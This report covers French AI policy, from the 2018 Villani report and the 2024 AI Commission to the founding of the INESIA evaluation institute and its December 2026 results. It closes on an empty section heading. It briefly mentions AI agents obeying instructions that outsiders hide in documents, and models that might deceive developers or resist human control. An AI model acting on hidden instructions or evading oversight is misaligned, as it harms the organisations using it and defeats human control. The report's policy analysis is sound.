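# INESIA and French AI policy: from the 2018 Villani report to the 2024 AI Commission and after

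## What did France set out to do about AI in 2018, and what came of it?

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is France's public institute for testing AI systems and studying their risks. The French government launched it on 31 January 2025 as a joint undertaking of four existing public bodies, with no legal entity of its own. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the Prime Minister, steers it jointly with the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the Economy Ministry's industrial policy arm. INESIA's place in French policy is open to dispute largely because of the DGE's role. The DGE also houses the national AI coordinator and runs much of the state's support for French AI companies, so the body responsible for helping those companies grow also helps direct the institute that would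 test their models.

### Safety institutes and the EU AI Act

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the harm they could do, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Such institutes mostly work by agreement with developers. They test models, sometimes before release, and report the results, but they generally do not license models or fine companies. The institutes have since formed an international network. France is the only EU member state in it, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of French AI policy by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court.

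Binding duties come from the EU AI Act, a regulation of June 2024. The Act treats a system as high-risk when it is used where a mistake could seriously harm someone's safety or rights, as in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Before it goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which in many cases the provider carries out itself.

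General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under separate rules. Their developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than a set amount of computation, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The duties take effect in stages, a delay that *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), a French Senate report on AI in business, lists among the features of European AI strategy. The Cour des comptes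 found that French AI companies remain wary of the Act because it comes on top of data-protection law and sector-specific rules.

None of this existed when France wrote its first AI strategy.

### The Villani report

In September 2017 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to propose an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani worked for six months with a small team drawn mainly from the French Digital Council, an advisory body. Throughout the resulting report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) warned about dependence on foreign technology companies. He argued that France and Europe were in many respects already "cybercolonies" of these companies and that market forces alone would not keep them politically independent, though he did not think Europe had to respond by creating its own equivalent of Google.

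Villani's economic proposals started with data, most of which was held by a handful of very large companies. He wanted the state to encourage firms to pool their data, to act as a trusted third party between them, and in some cases to compel them to open data of public interest. Industrial policy would concentrate on health, ecology, transport, and defence and security. *The Report in 10 Pages*, the mission's own summary, justifies this choice by the need to build on what the French economy already does well. For research, he proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a supercomputer, better pay for early-career researchers, and tripling the number of people trained in AI.

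The report devoted one part to ethics, with auditing near the start. The French original, Villani (2018), lists three proposals for opening the "black box": develop the auditing of AI systems, develop their evaluation by citizens, and support research on explainability, meaning ways to understand why a system produced a given output. In the passage on audits in the English web edition, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, Villani assumed that there would be public auditors and argued that they should not do the work alone. He suggested incentives for members of the public to make their data available for research, and for associations that defend social rights and freedoms. With their help, auditors could assemble many different user profiles and see how a system treats each of them. He thought that the right to data portability, which lets people obtain a copy of their own data, might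 be one of the best ways to do this.

The audit Villani had in mind would check for unfairness and opacity in systems that help decide about loans, housing or health. According to AI for Humanity's text of the executive summary, he also proposed ethics teaching for engineers and a "discrimination impact assessment" modelled on the privacy assessments that the law already required. His report also had a section each on police prediction software and autonomous weapons. Such an audit differs from testing a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, and hardly any such models existed in early 2018.

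Villani also called for a shared pool of AI skills to help the state use AI, but in a separate chapter, some eighty pages from his discussion of the expertise needed to check it. He placed the pool among the measures for modernising government, next to a national coordinator and the state's digital strategy. The idea of a standing corps of auditors advanced slowly. In 2021, *L'auditeur interne et les algorithmes d'IA*, a paper on finance from the French internal auditors' institute (IFACI), still listed a sworn audit function and a public corps of experts among several options under discussion, alongside approved private firms.

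### The first phase, 2018–2022

The Villani report dates from 28 March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on AI at the Collège de France the next day (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, 2018, *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*). The government announced four aims: to strengthen AI research and higher education, to open up data, to support the economic sectors AI would affect most, and to set an ethical framework for AI.

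The budget did not follow those aims. It had five strands, and none of them was for ethics. The Cour des comptes reconstructed what the state planned to spend and what it committed:

| Strand | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education (below doctorate) | 128 | 0 |
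| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

These figures are approximate because the ministries in charge had kept no rigorous account of the money, much of which came from relabelled existing programmes. They had great trouble giving the auditors consistent numbers. Still, research clearly received more than planned, by about €143 million, while the economy strand lost more than two thirds of its planned funding.

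Research is also where the strategy produced results. Four interdisciplinary institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, brought together 150 research chairs, much as Villani had proposed, though they only got going properly in 2021. The Jean Zay supercomputer opened near Paris in 2019 with 16 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a million billion operations per second), compared with 200 for the American supercomputer Summit, and demand exceeded its capacity even after each extension. Researchers used public computing for BigScience, a project whose language model Bloom performed about as well as its contemporary GPT-3. Nobody turned Bloom into a product, which the Cour des comptes attributes to the lack of strong governance that could have brought companies and money together around it.

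France's record on data is poor. The state's main project was the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to gather the French population's health records for research, which cost about €80 million. The government hosted it on an American company's cloud. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that nobody could wholly rule out access by US intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but did not. In January 2022 it gave up seeking the data-protection authority's permission to hold a copy of the main health databases, because it expected a refusal.

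The "Challenges IA" programme paired AI developers with ten companies and seven public bodies in Villani's four priority sectors. These sponsors adopted the technology in about one case in ten. The Cour des comptes, drawing on the DGE's own assessment, attributes this to the lack of any rigorous evaluation of whether the systems were robust enough for the job. This matters for the later history of INESIA because a lack of testing was already holding back the industrial side of the strategy.

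Some of the trouble came from how the state managed the strategy. More than twenty bodies took part in the first phase. The national coordinator, who had little more than one deputy for staff, began in a service of the Prime Minister. In March 2020 the coordinator moved to the DGE, the industrial policy directorate, and as a result AI policy as a whole came to be based there. Over time the administration stopped tracking its own indicators.

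### The second phase, 2023–2025

The government announced a second phase in November 2021 without having evaluated the first. The new aim was to spread AI through the economy. The government promised €1.5 billion of state money but allocated only €1,055 million. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The Cour des comptes reports a spending rate of 35%, which is the share of commitments paid out; the share of the total allocation is 27%. Most of the programmes started one to three years after they were announced. The largest, nine university "AI clusters" that succeeded the institutes, received its first commitments only at the end of 2024.

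ChatGPT had meanwhile disrupted the plan. The 2021 strategy did not treat generative AI as a priority, and by early 2023 France had only one company working on generative models. The coordinator quickly redirected €136 million, including €58 million for openly shared models, data and tools and €40 million to more than triple Jean Zay's capacity. Within months, about ten French companies had entered the field, the best known being Mistral AI. The Cour des comptes calls this a success, which it was by European standards.

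The money for it came from other programmes, which general budget cuts also reduced. Funding for the clusters fell from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five. The only scheme that helped ordinary companies adopt AI fell from €25 million to €10 million, or 1% of a budget whose declared purpose was adoption. Officials had decided that investing in French AI start-ups that could become champions would do more for the economy than helping their customers. Two thirds of the money still went to research and higher education.

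Michallet and Garnier put the cost of the national strategy at €2.4 billion, which matches the total for its two phases. The Cour des comptes reviewed Villani's recommendations with help from the national coordinator and judged that about a third were still largely to be done in 2025.

### Trust, ethics and evaluation

The French strategy rarely mentioned AI safety. It used the term *IA de confiance*, trustworthy AI, which in the first phase mainly meant AI that an aircraft maker or a railway could rely on. In July 2018 the government's Innovation Council made securing AI systems, certifying them and making them reliable one of its two "grand challenges". The challenge funded a research platform on the safety of autonomous vehicles, work to bring French companies into the bodies that write technical standards, and Confiance.ai, an industrial programme that put more than a hundred software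 components online. This work was serious and met a clear need, as the one-in-ten adoption rate shows, but it depended on a few people. The Cour des comptes found that when the coordinators of the grand challenges left, momentum faded and the state no longer kept proper track of funding or results.

Work on ethics continued in smaller projects. The armed forces ministry set up an ethics committee in 2020, which gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. In a pilot project called RegalIA, researchers from Inria, the national computer science institute, assisted PEReN, a state unit that analyses how digital platforms work. RegalIA came closer than anything else in the first phase to the public expertise for examining algorithms that Villani had called for. Inria and PEReN both later became members of INESIA.

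The second phase included a €221 million budget heading, a fifth of the total, for trustworthy AI, "embedded" AI (systems that run inside cars and other devices) and "frugal" AI (systems that use little energy). Most of the money was for hardware: €65.6 million for embedded components, €50 million for microelectronics and €24.9 million for research facilities linked to new chips. Testing facilities for health, farming, cities and manufacturing received €7.4 million. The evaluation and security of models, meaning INESIA, received €36 million, or 3.4% of the second phase. The measure of success for the whole heading was the amount of money that French AI start-ups raised from investors, which was also the indicator for generative AI and does not measure whether systems are trustworthy.

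A €73 million research programme, designed from late 2021, included grants for projects on trustworthy AI. According to the Cour des comptes, one reason for the programme was the wish to control the risk of AI getting out of hand. This was the closest that either phase came to a concern with advanced AI before 2025.

The Cour des comptes is more generous and calls the progress on trust real. France won a part in all five European calls for AI testing facilities, where developers can try out their systems and check that they comply with the law. It also leads the only project preparing the EU's own testing structures under the AI Act. These are solid achievements, but they are also services to developers, and the auditors say that trust and frugality were part of an industrial policy, useful because they make French AI more competitive. The Cour's review also covers criminal uses of AI, including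 the design of chemical and biological weapons, but the work it describes there is that of Viginum, a service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate.

Safety was never a priority in these two phases, but some funding went to reliability, because industry needed it, and to research on trust, as part of wider support for research. Until January 2025 France had no public programme for testing what malicious users could do with the most capable models. No other government had one before 2023 either, so France can fairly be faulted for a delay of a little over a year. Within that year the AI Commission, a government-appointed panel, delivered its own report, which has a chapter on "controlling, auditing, protecting" in the French government's English edition.

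INESIA was then added to the accounts of a phase that was nearly over. By 30 June 2025, five months after its launch, the state had not chosen an operator to handle the €36 million and had committed none of it. In November the Cour des comptes was still urging the government to make the institute operational.

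## What did the 2024 AI Commission propose, and how much of it concerned safety?

Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, set up the AI Commission in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and asked it to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The other thirteen members included Yann Le Cun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI. The commission heard from 600 experts and interested parties, ran an online consultation that drew about 7,000 responses, and finished in under six months. It gave its report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French data-access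 centre CASD.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is mostly about economic decline and how to avoid it. Only 10 of the 100 largest technology companies were European at the end of 2023. In 2022, investors put $56.8 billion of venture capital into AI in the United States and $2.8 billion in France. Relative to the size of each economy, the American figure was three to four times the French one. One American company had 80% of the world market for designing GPUs, the chips used to train models. The Commission feared that France would pay foreign suppliers for AI, as it already did for much of its software, and that its other industries would lose ground to competitors that adopted AI faster. It estimated that wide adoption could raise French GDP by €250–420 billion after ten years. It ruled out self-sufficiency as unaffordable and wanted France to lead in a few parts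 of the industry, so that other countries would depend on France as well.

### The plan and its cost

The Commission asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, but its cost table adds up to €27.4 billion, or about €5.5 billion a year, more than twice the combined cost of both earlier phases of the national strategy. A €10 billion "France & AI" fund would invest in AI start-ups and help smaller firms modernise. The state would supply €3 billion and companies €7 billion, or around €25 million each if the 250 largest French-controlled firms all took part.

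The Commission set a 2024 computing target of at least 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, from private operators. That was 3% of Nvidia's expected output, which matched France's share of world GDP. It proposed that the state organise joint purchases, guarantee customers for new data centres, and give a tax credit to companies that rented computing power in France.

The Commission wanted to abolish some of the prior authorisations that researchers need for health records. It also wanted to add innovation to the mandate of the CNIL, the data-protection authority whose expected refusal had stalled the Health Data Hub. The Commission estimated that public researchers lost at least a third of their time to paperwork. It proposed an "AI exception" for them, an experiment with fixed response times for their requests and simpler routes to salaries above €80,000. It also proposed at least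 doubling public funding for AI research.

The report groups most of its 25 recommendations under three headings and places the first five before them:

| Heading | Recommendations | Cost over five years (€ million) | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public debate, jobs research, open models, environment) | 5 | 115 | 0.4% |
| Humanism (training, public services, health, schools) | 6 | 10,920 | 39.9% |
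| Sovereignty (investment, chips, computing, data, talent) | 10 | 16,046 | 58.6% |
| Responsibility (world governance, evaluation, competition) | 4 | 320 | 1.2% |

The Commission proposed spending €300 million of the €320 million for responsibility on diplomacy. It proposed €15 million, or €3 million a year, for evaluating AI systems (recommendation 24), and €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry. Cost is an imperfect measure of priority, because a competition rule or a transparency duty costs the state little, and the Commission put the cost of both at zero. But testing does need money for specialist staff and computing power. The state later set aside €36 million for INESIA, more than double the €15 million the Commission had proposed for evaluation.

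### The Commission's view of risk

The Commission concluded that people should not fear AI, though it called for vigilance, as with any tool. It compared AI to railways and electricity, which had aroused imaginary fears but also caused real accidents. It held that today's systems "will not lead to the end of humanity".

Some of the risks the Commission described come from flaws in the models themselves. Models work with probabilities, so they make confident mistakes, such as the fictitious cases that an American lawyer took from ChatGPT, and they repeat biases in their training data. Other risks come from malicious users, who can produce forgeries and disinformation or attack computer networks. The Commission saw no sign that AI would permanently favour criminals, provided that the people defending against them could use it too. Citing a red-team study (in which testers play the attackers)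 by the American research organisation RAND, it concluded that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. This finding applies only to the models of the time.

Among the risks to society as a whole, the Commission singled out the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries, companies and people. It asked for "a determined response" through industrial and competition policy. It therefore proposed largely the same remedy for this risk as for economic decline, which was to develop more French and European AI.

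The Commission gave extinction much less weight. It argued that no system yet outperformed people at every task, and that dangers that might never materialise could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy. It still thought them serious enough that France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks. This position is defensible, but the Commission hardly engaged with people who disagreed. It described a 2023 declaration ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear conflict, but its footnote cites a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. It also reported a survey in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause, and treated the result as a sign of ordinary fear of new technology.

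The Commission also judged that open models, which anyone can download and modify, posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It valued them because outsiders can inspect them and new companies can build on them. It conceded that they cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70%, but argued that restricting new ones would not reduce the risk because suitable models were already in circulation. This reasoning applies only to abilities that existing models have. A future open model might be the first to spread a dangerous ability, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

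In a separate chapter, the Commission asked whether France should prepare for an AI "smarter than us" and answered yes. It expected machines to overtake people in more and more fields, but was unsure how long this would take. It thought personal assistants would probably help people with every task by the end of the decade, while robots would lag behind because the physical world is harder to handle. It also described a bad future in which AI weakens democracy, workers find themselves out of place, and a few companies absorb most of the wealth. The chapter does not cover the possibility of people losing control of the systems themselves.

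Much of this depends on the Commission's view that machines will overtake people gradually. Slow progress would give institutions time to adapt, as they did to electricity. If progress were fast, a country would need to have people who can test advanced models in place before it had clear evidence of a problem. The Commission thought a sudden leap was unlikely, but gave little argument for this beyond the difficulties of robotics. Neither its chapter on this question nor the one on fear contains a recommendation.

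### Evaluating AI systems

Section 2.3.2 of the Commission's report is about giving France the capacity to evaluate AI systems. The Commission cited tests showing that poorly controlled models could produce discriminatory results, reveal confidential information from their training data, generate child sexual abuse material or threaten their users. Developers therefore have to show that their precautions reduce such risks to an acceptable level, and that their products work as intended. This is hard for a general-purpose model, because other companies later adapt it for their own uses.

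Buyers and public authorities need evaluation to decide whether to trust a system that somebody else built, especially in health, policing or recruitment. The state also has to keep checking how well systems work and whether they treat people unfairly, so that it notices new dangers early.

The Commission expected demand for evaluation to come partly from sellers, who could use good results to stand out from competitors, and partly from the law. The EU AI Act, then close to adoption, would add its conformity assessments to the existing rules for particular products. For example, an X-ray machine that contains AI must still pass the tests that apply to any X-ray machine.

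There was still no agreement on what to test for. The Act sets general requirements such as robustness, and technical standards have to turn them into criteria an assessor can check, for instance by defining what counts as unbiased recruitment software. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. The French Commission considered this a political choice, since the standards would define in practice the values that AI must respect, and it did not want to leave that choice entirely to companies. It wanted standards that were consistent across countries, that changed with the technology and that developers could build into the automatic testing tools they already used. It also admitted that the field was immature and that, although red teaming looked promising, nobody agreed on what a thorough exercise should include.

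The Commission proposed that France leave supervision with the authorities that already knew each market and support them with pooled testing capacity. The state would help "notified bodies", the organisations that assess products under the Act, become more competent, and would encourage voluntary certification. A footnote names two French bodies that already offered AI certification: Afnor Certification, part of the national standards organisation, and LNE, the national testing laboratory, which later became a member of INESIA.

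The Commission explicitly rejected a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'". It thought such an office would make the French system less resilient and keep sector authorities from building their own AI skills, which every regulator needs if AI is a general-purpose technology.

This is a sensible plan for checking products, but it fits less well with the Commission's earlier call for the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems. The section on evaluation has no proposal for getting access to such models, testing them before release or responding to bad test results.

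### The Institut Montaigne's proposal

Two months earlier, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had argued for almost the opposite arrangement. Milo Rignell's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) proposed that France open an AI evaluation centre that year by bringing together its existing bodies. The centre would prepare the way for a French AI authority created by law. The authority would mainly evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, but would also help companies manage those risks and comply with the AI Act.

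The Institut Montaigne argued in part that France had fallen behind. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had all announced safety institutes in late 2023, while France, which was about to host the next major summit, had nothing comparable. The Institut also pointed to the speed of progress. ChatGPT's original model beat 25% of candidates on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and GPT-4 beat 80%. Developers were also connecting models to search engines, programming tools and remotely operated laboratories so that they could act as well as write.

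Its best argument, though, was that evaluation is useful whatever a country's approach to regulation. Evaluation gives a state without strict rules a minimum safety net, because officials who discover an unacceptable risk can still step in, and it helps a state that has rules to update them as the technology changes.

The Commission's best reply is its case for sector authorities. This is a strong argument against a single regulator for every use of AI, because a medical regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a new AI authority would. It is a much weaker argument against a centre for testing general-purpose models, because whether a model could help someone attack a computer network is not a health, transport or finance question. The two proposals were also more similar than they look, since a centre that pooled the skills of existing bodies could have supplied the shared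 testing capacity that the Commission wanted. INESIA, once created, resembled such a centre much more than the authority that was supposed to follow it.

### A World AI Organization

The Commission's international proposals were bolder than its domestic ones. It counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and found that none was binding or had the resources to govern the technology. It therefore proposed that a coalition of like-minded countries set up a World AI Organization, starting at the summit France was due to host. The body would set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, assess the state of knowledge about AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit.

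States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. Individual members from research, public-interest organisations, companies and local territories would hold the other half, and the two groups would share the costs equally. The Commission wanted to include companies because they do much of the research and spread the technology around the world. It recognised that a few large firms could dominate a purely private body, and suggested that a largely autonomous unit with guarantees of impartiality should write the standards.

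The Commission also proposed an International Fund for Public Interest AI, with about €500 million a year for open AI services and independent research. Large investors in computing power would also set aside 1% of that power for developing countries. The Commission kept the fund separate from the organisation partly to avoid conflicts of interest between setting standards and financing projects. It did not apply the same principle in France, where its cost table puts the Ministry of the Economy in charge of evaluating AI systems and, jointly with the Prime Minister's office, of investing in French AI companies.

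### The counter-report and the parliamentary report

*IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a counter-report whose title replaced the Commission's "ambition" with "fears", called the Commission's work a missed opportunity. Fourteen experts and five organisations backed it. The best answer in the Commission's text is that governments should deal first with harms they can observe, and that the Commission still asked for binding world standards and the capacity to test advanced models. This answer is partly convincing on international policy, but the critics had a good case about France itself, because the Commission called that testing capacity essential and then left it out of its detailed plan.

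Parliament's science office, a joint body of deputies and senators, took a calmer view. It questioned Aghion and Bouverot less than two weeks after they delivered their report (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). In November 2024 three members of the office, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, published their own report. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of their presentation, they thought it better to understand AI than to fear it, an attitude close to the Commission's, and quoted Marie Curie in support.

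Sabatou and colleagues compared the French strategy with those of six other EU countries and eleven countries outside the EU, and analysed about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, whereas the Commission had proposed a single design of its own. The Commission could reply that it had considered earlier models and found them inadequate. In its view, organisations made up only of states leave out companies and civil society, and copying air transport's split between an industry body and a UN agency would give a few AI firms too much weight. The three parliamentarians made 18 recommendations, five of them for France to support at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the Commission had hoped to lay the foundations of its world organisation.

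## What is INESIA, and what has it done?

### From Seoul to the launch

In March 2024, the AI Commission advised against a single AI safety office. Two months later, France, the European Union and several other countries adopted the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI at the summit that followed the one at Bletchley Park. Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad, reports in *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) that the French government later presented INESIA as a concrete step towards the declaration's priorities.

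France joined the international network of AI safety institutes before it had an institute of its own. In a December 2024 review of the national strategy for the trade publication ActuIA, the national AI coordinator wrote that France was the only EU member state in the network "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". The coordinator was inferring the institute from the membership. At that point, France had a working arrangement between public bodies. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, dates Inria's joint work on these topics with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI to more than a year before INESIA's launch, and the bilateral agreements behind that work were several years older. The launch was supposed to add a common strategy.

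Clara Chappaz, the secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025 (LNE, 2025). Six days later, a week of events around the AI summit began in Paris.

The Economy Ministry presented the new institute mostly as a way to support growth. In a statement quoted by Campus France, it said France needed tools to guarantee AI's security "in order to support its development" and to provide a framework for its use in medicine, education, industry and information. This is close to the older idea of trustworthy AI, in which testing helps French companies sell. But the government also spoke of guaranteeing national security, which is a separate aim. The French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Campus France's translation uses both words for INESIA, so it was unclear from the name which would take priority.

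### Four members and two supervisors

| Member | What it is | What it brings to INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The state's cybersecurity agency, part of the SGDSN | Knowledge of how attackers break into computer systems |
| Inria | A public research institute with its own legal personality | Research on AI and on methods for testing it |
| LNE | A public testing laboratory with its own legal personality | Measurement, testing and certification |
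| PEReN | A government unit based at the Economy Ministry | Analysis of platforms and algorithms for regulators |

LNE has the longest record in testing. It says it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images, or that control robots. Most of that experience is with products built for a particular task, where the tester can define a correct result in advance, which is harder to do for a general-purpose model.

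Of INESIA's four members, ANSSI belongs to one of its supervisors, the SGDSN, and PEReN is in the same ministry as the other, the DGE. The two supervisors, one responsible for security and the other for industrial policy, agree on a programme, which the members carry out with their own staff. Inria and LNE, the other two members, keep their own management and have plenty of other work. The arrangement was quick to set up and avoided duplicating skills the state already had, but nobody works only for INESIA unless a member assigns them to it.

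Inria confirms that INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hold money, sign contracts or hire staff in its own name. This is why the state needed an operator for its €36 million. But not all of INESIA's limits come from its legal form. The CNIL has no separate legal personality either, yet it can inspect and fine companies because Parliament gave it those powers.

INESIA has no such law behind it. The government put existing bodies under a common name and gave them three missions. According to LNE, these are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. None of these missions lets INESIA demand access to a model, require tests before release, or block a release. INESIA can test any model that the public can download or pay to use, but it needs the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model or a version without its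 safeguards.

### Support for regulators and the international network

The third mission, regulatory support, brings INESIA closest to real powers, although other bodies hold them. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Specialists from INESIA's members have relevant skills, but the experts must be independent of AI developers. National authorities that supervise high-risk systems also need technical help, because few have their own AI laboratories. The AI Commission had wanted pooled testing capacity for this purpose. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of a scientific day held in December 2026, says that INESIA's work supports the application of the Act at European level, but describes no particular case.

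INESIA represents France in the international network of institutes. LNE counted ten members in February 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Campus France also lists the European Commission, so INESIA's partners in technical work include the body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The network has since changed its name to emphasize measurement and evaluation. ANSSI now calls it the international network of AI evaluation institutes, but still uses the English abbreviation AISI, for AI safety institute.

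The new emphasis suits France, which has a measurement laboratory among INESIA's founders and an industrial policy that promotes reliable products. It also makes scientific sense, because two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different results if one phrases the instructions better, allows more attempts or connects the model to more tools. Until testers agree on these conditions, a low score may only mean that the model could have done better under different ones. Common methods also let a small institute use other countries' results, which is important for INESIA because its resources are limited.

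### Inria's research programme

In September 2026, Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, describes it as a scientific roadmap for "the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence", wording that nearly matches INESIA's full name.

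According to LaLIST, however, Inria runs the programme within France 2030, the state investment plan that also supports INESIA, and as part of its mission as the national "programme agency" for digital research, which involves organising research beyond its own laboratories. The notice does not mention INESIA or connect the €13.5 million with INESIA's €36 million, so it would be wrong to add the two sums or treat one as part of the other.

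The programme's subjects clearly overlap with INESIA's, and INESIA should benefit if the programme produces better tests. The programme's budget is nine tenths of what the AI Commission had proposed for all evaluation of AI systems over five years. But research money does not give the state a permanent team that can examine a new model in the week it comes out. Researchers choose questions whose answers they can publish, and often work on them for several years, while a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs an answer quickly and may not be able to publish it.

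### The results of December 2026

INESIA presented its work on 7 December 2026, at a day of talks on AI evaluation and security. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes what INESIA published that day, 22 months after its launch, as its first work. The article describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models, but trying to have influence in AI safety.

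ANSSI divides the work into four strands:

| Strand | What INESIA set out to measure |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | How far AI models can contribute to an attack on a computer system |
| AI agents | The same, in ANSSI's wording |
| Chemical, biological and related risks | What sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share |
| Information manipulation | How models position themselves towards narratives in public debate |

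ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on the cybersecurity work. They started from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. ANSSI stresses the defensive value of these abilities, since a model that finds a weakness quickly can help a system's owner repair it. The same ability helps an attacker who finds the weakness first. A useful evaluation therefore has to establish whether a model can find flaws, how much skill the user still needs, what the attempt costs, and whether defenders can make repairs at the same speed.

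ANSSI names no models and gives no scores in its account of the report, so it is unclear from that account whether the testers included any model from Mistral AI. Including one would be a simple way for INESIA to show that it treats French developers like any others.

ANSSI describes the agent strand in exactly the same words as the cybersecurity one, which is probably an editing error. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. ANSSI also says the work as a whole informs its security recommendations, including those for deploying AI agents, which suggests that the agent strand dealt at least partly with the risks agents create for the organisations using them. An agent that can read a company's email and run programs on its network is a security problem because it may obey an instruction that an outsider has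 hidden in a document. Even if nobody intends an attack, it may do harm by misunderstanding an instruction.

The third strand's French title is *Risques NRBC-E* (nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive risks), but ANSSI mentions only biology and chemistry in describing what INESIA measured. How much knowledge a model provides in a test depends on what it has learned and whether its safeguards stop it from answering. The result is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary user could obtain from a model that runs only on its developer's computers. It is a poor guide for an open model, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove the safeguards. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a high score would justify closer study but would not by itself prove that the model makes an attack likely.

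The fourth strand is the furthest from what people usually mean by AI safety. INESIA studied how models respond to competing accounts of public affairs, rather than whether someone can use them to mass-produce propaganda. A chatbot that repeats a foreign government's version of events could mislead its users without anyone misusing it. But a state body has to decide which narratives to test and what counts as a good answer, and in a domestic political argument this could easily look like the government grading chatbots on their opinions. ANSSI ties the results to detecting and describing foreign manipulation, a narrower and more defensible purpose. This is the work of Viginum, which is part of the SGDSN but not one of INESIA's four members.

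All four strands serve the aim ANSSI describes as adapting the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security, so INESIA has put security first for now. The strands do not cover the reliability of ordinary AI products, which was the first mission on LNE's list and the main concern of the earlier national strategy, and LNE did not co-write the cybersecurity report. Putting security first is a sensible use of a small budget, because certification bodies and private firms can check products but lack the state's classified knowledge of real attacks. The strands also leave a gap, because ANSSI describes none of them as testing whether a model might deceive its developers or resist human control, though it includes the behaviour of advanced AI in INESIA's general remit.

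### Plans for 2027 and the British comparison

ANSSI lists five aims for INESIA for 2027, including strengthening its evaluation methods and developing "sovereign" skills in adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If France had to rely on foreign companies for this testing, it would learn about weaknesses only when those companies chose to share them. INESIA also plans to follow investigations into what went wrong when an AI system caused trouble, which could complement the incident reports that the AI Act requires.

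The remaining two aims are closer ties with other French organisations that evaluate AI and more technical cooperation with the foreign institutes. France's private specialists include Giskard, Kili Technology and Prism Eval, which the national coordinator named in ActuIA in 2024. Working with them would give INESIA more capacity than its members can spare, although firms that sell testing to developers have a commercial interest in keeping those developers as customers. None of the five aims concerns a legal basis for INESIA or guaranteed access to models before their release.

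The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, has much greater resources than INESIA but similarly lacks formal power. In 2023, the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, about three times what France later set aside for INESIA. The institute also recruited its own technical staff instead of sharing those of four other bodies. This makes it easier to build new tests when the old ones become too easy. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026), published five days before INESIA presented its results, suggests that this can happen fast.

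## Does French backing for Mistral AI conflict with safety oversight?

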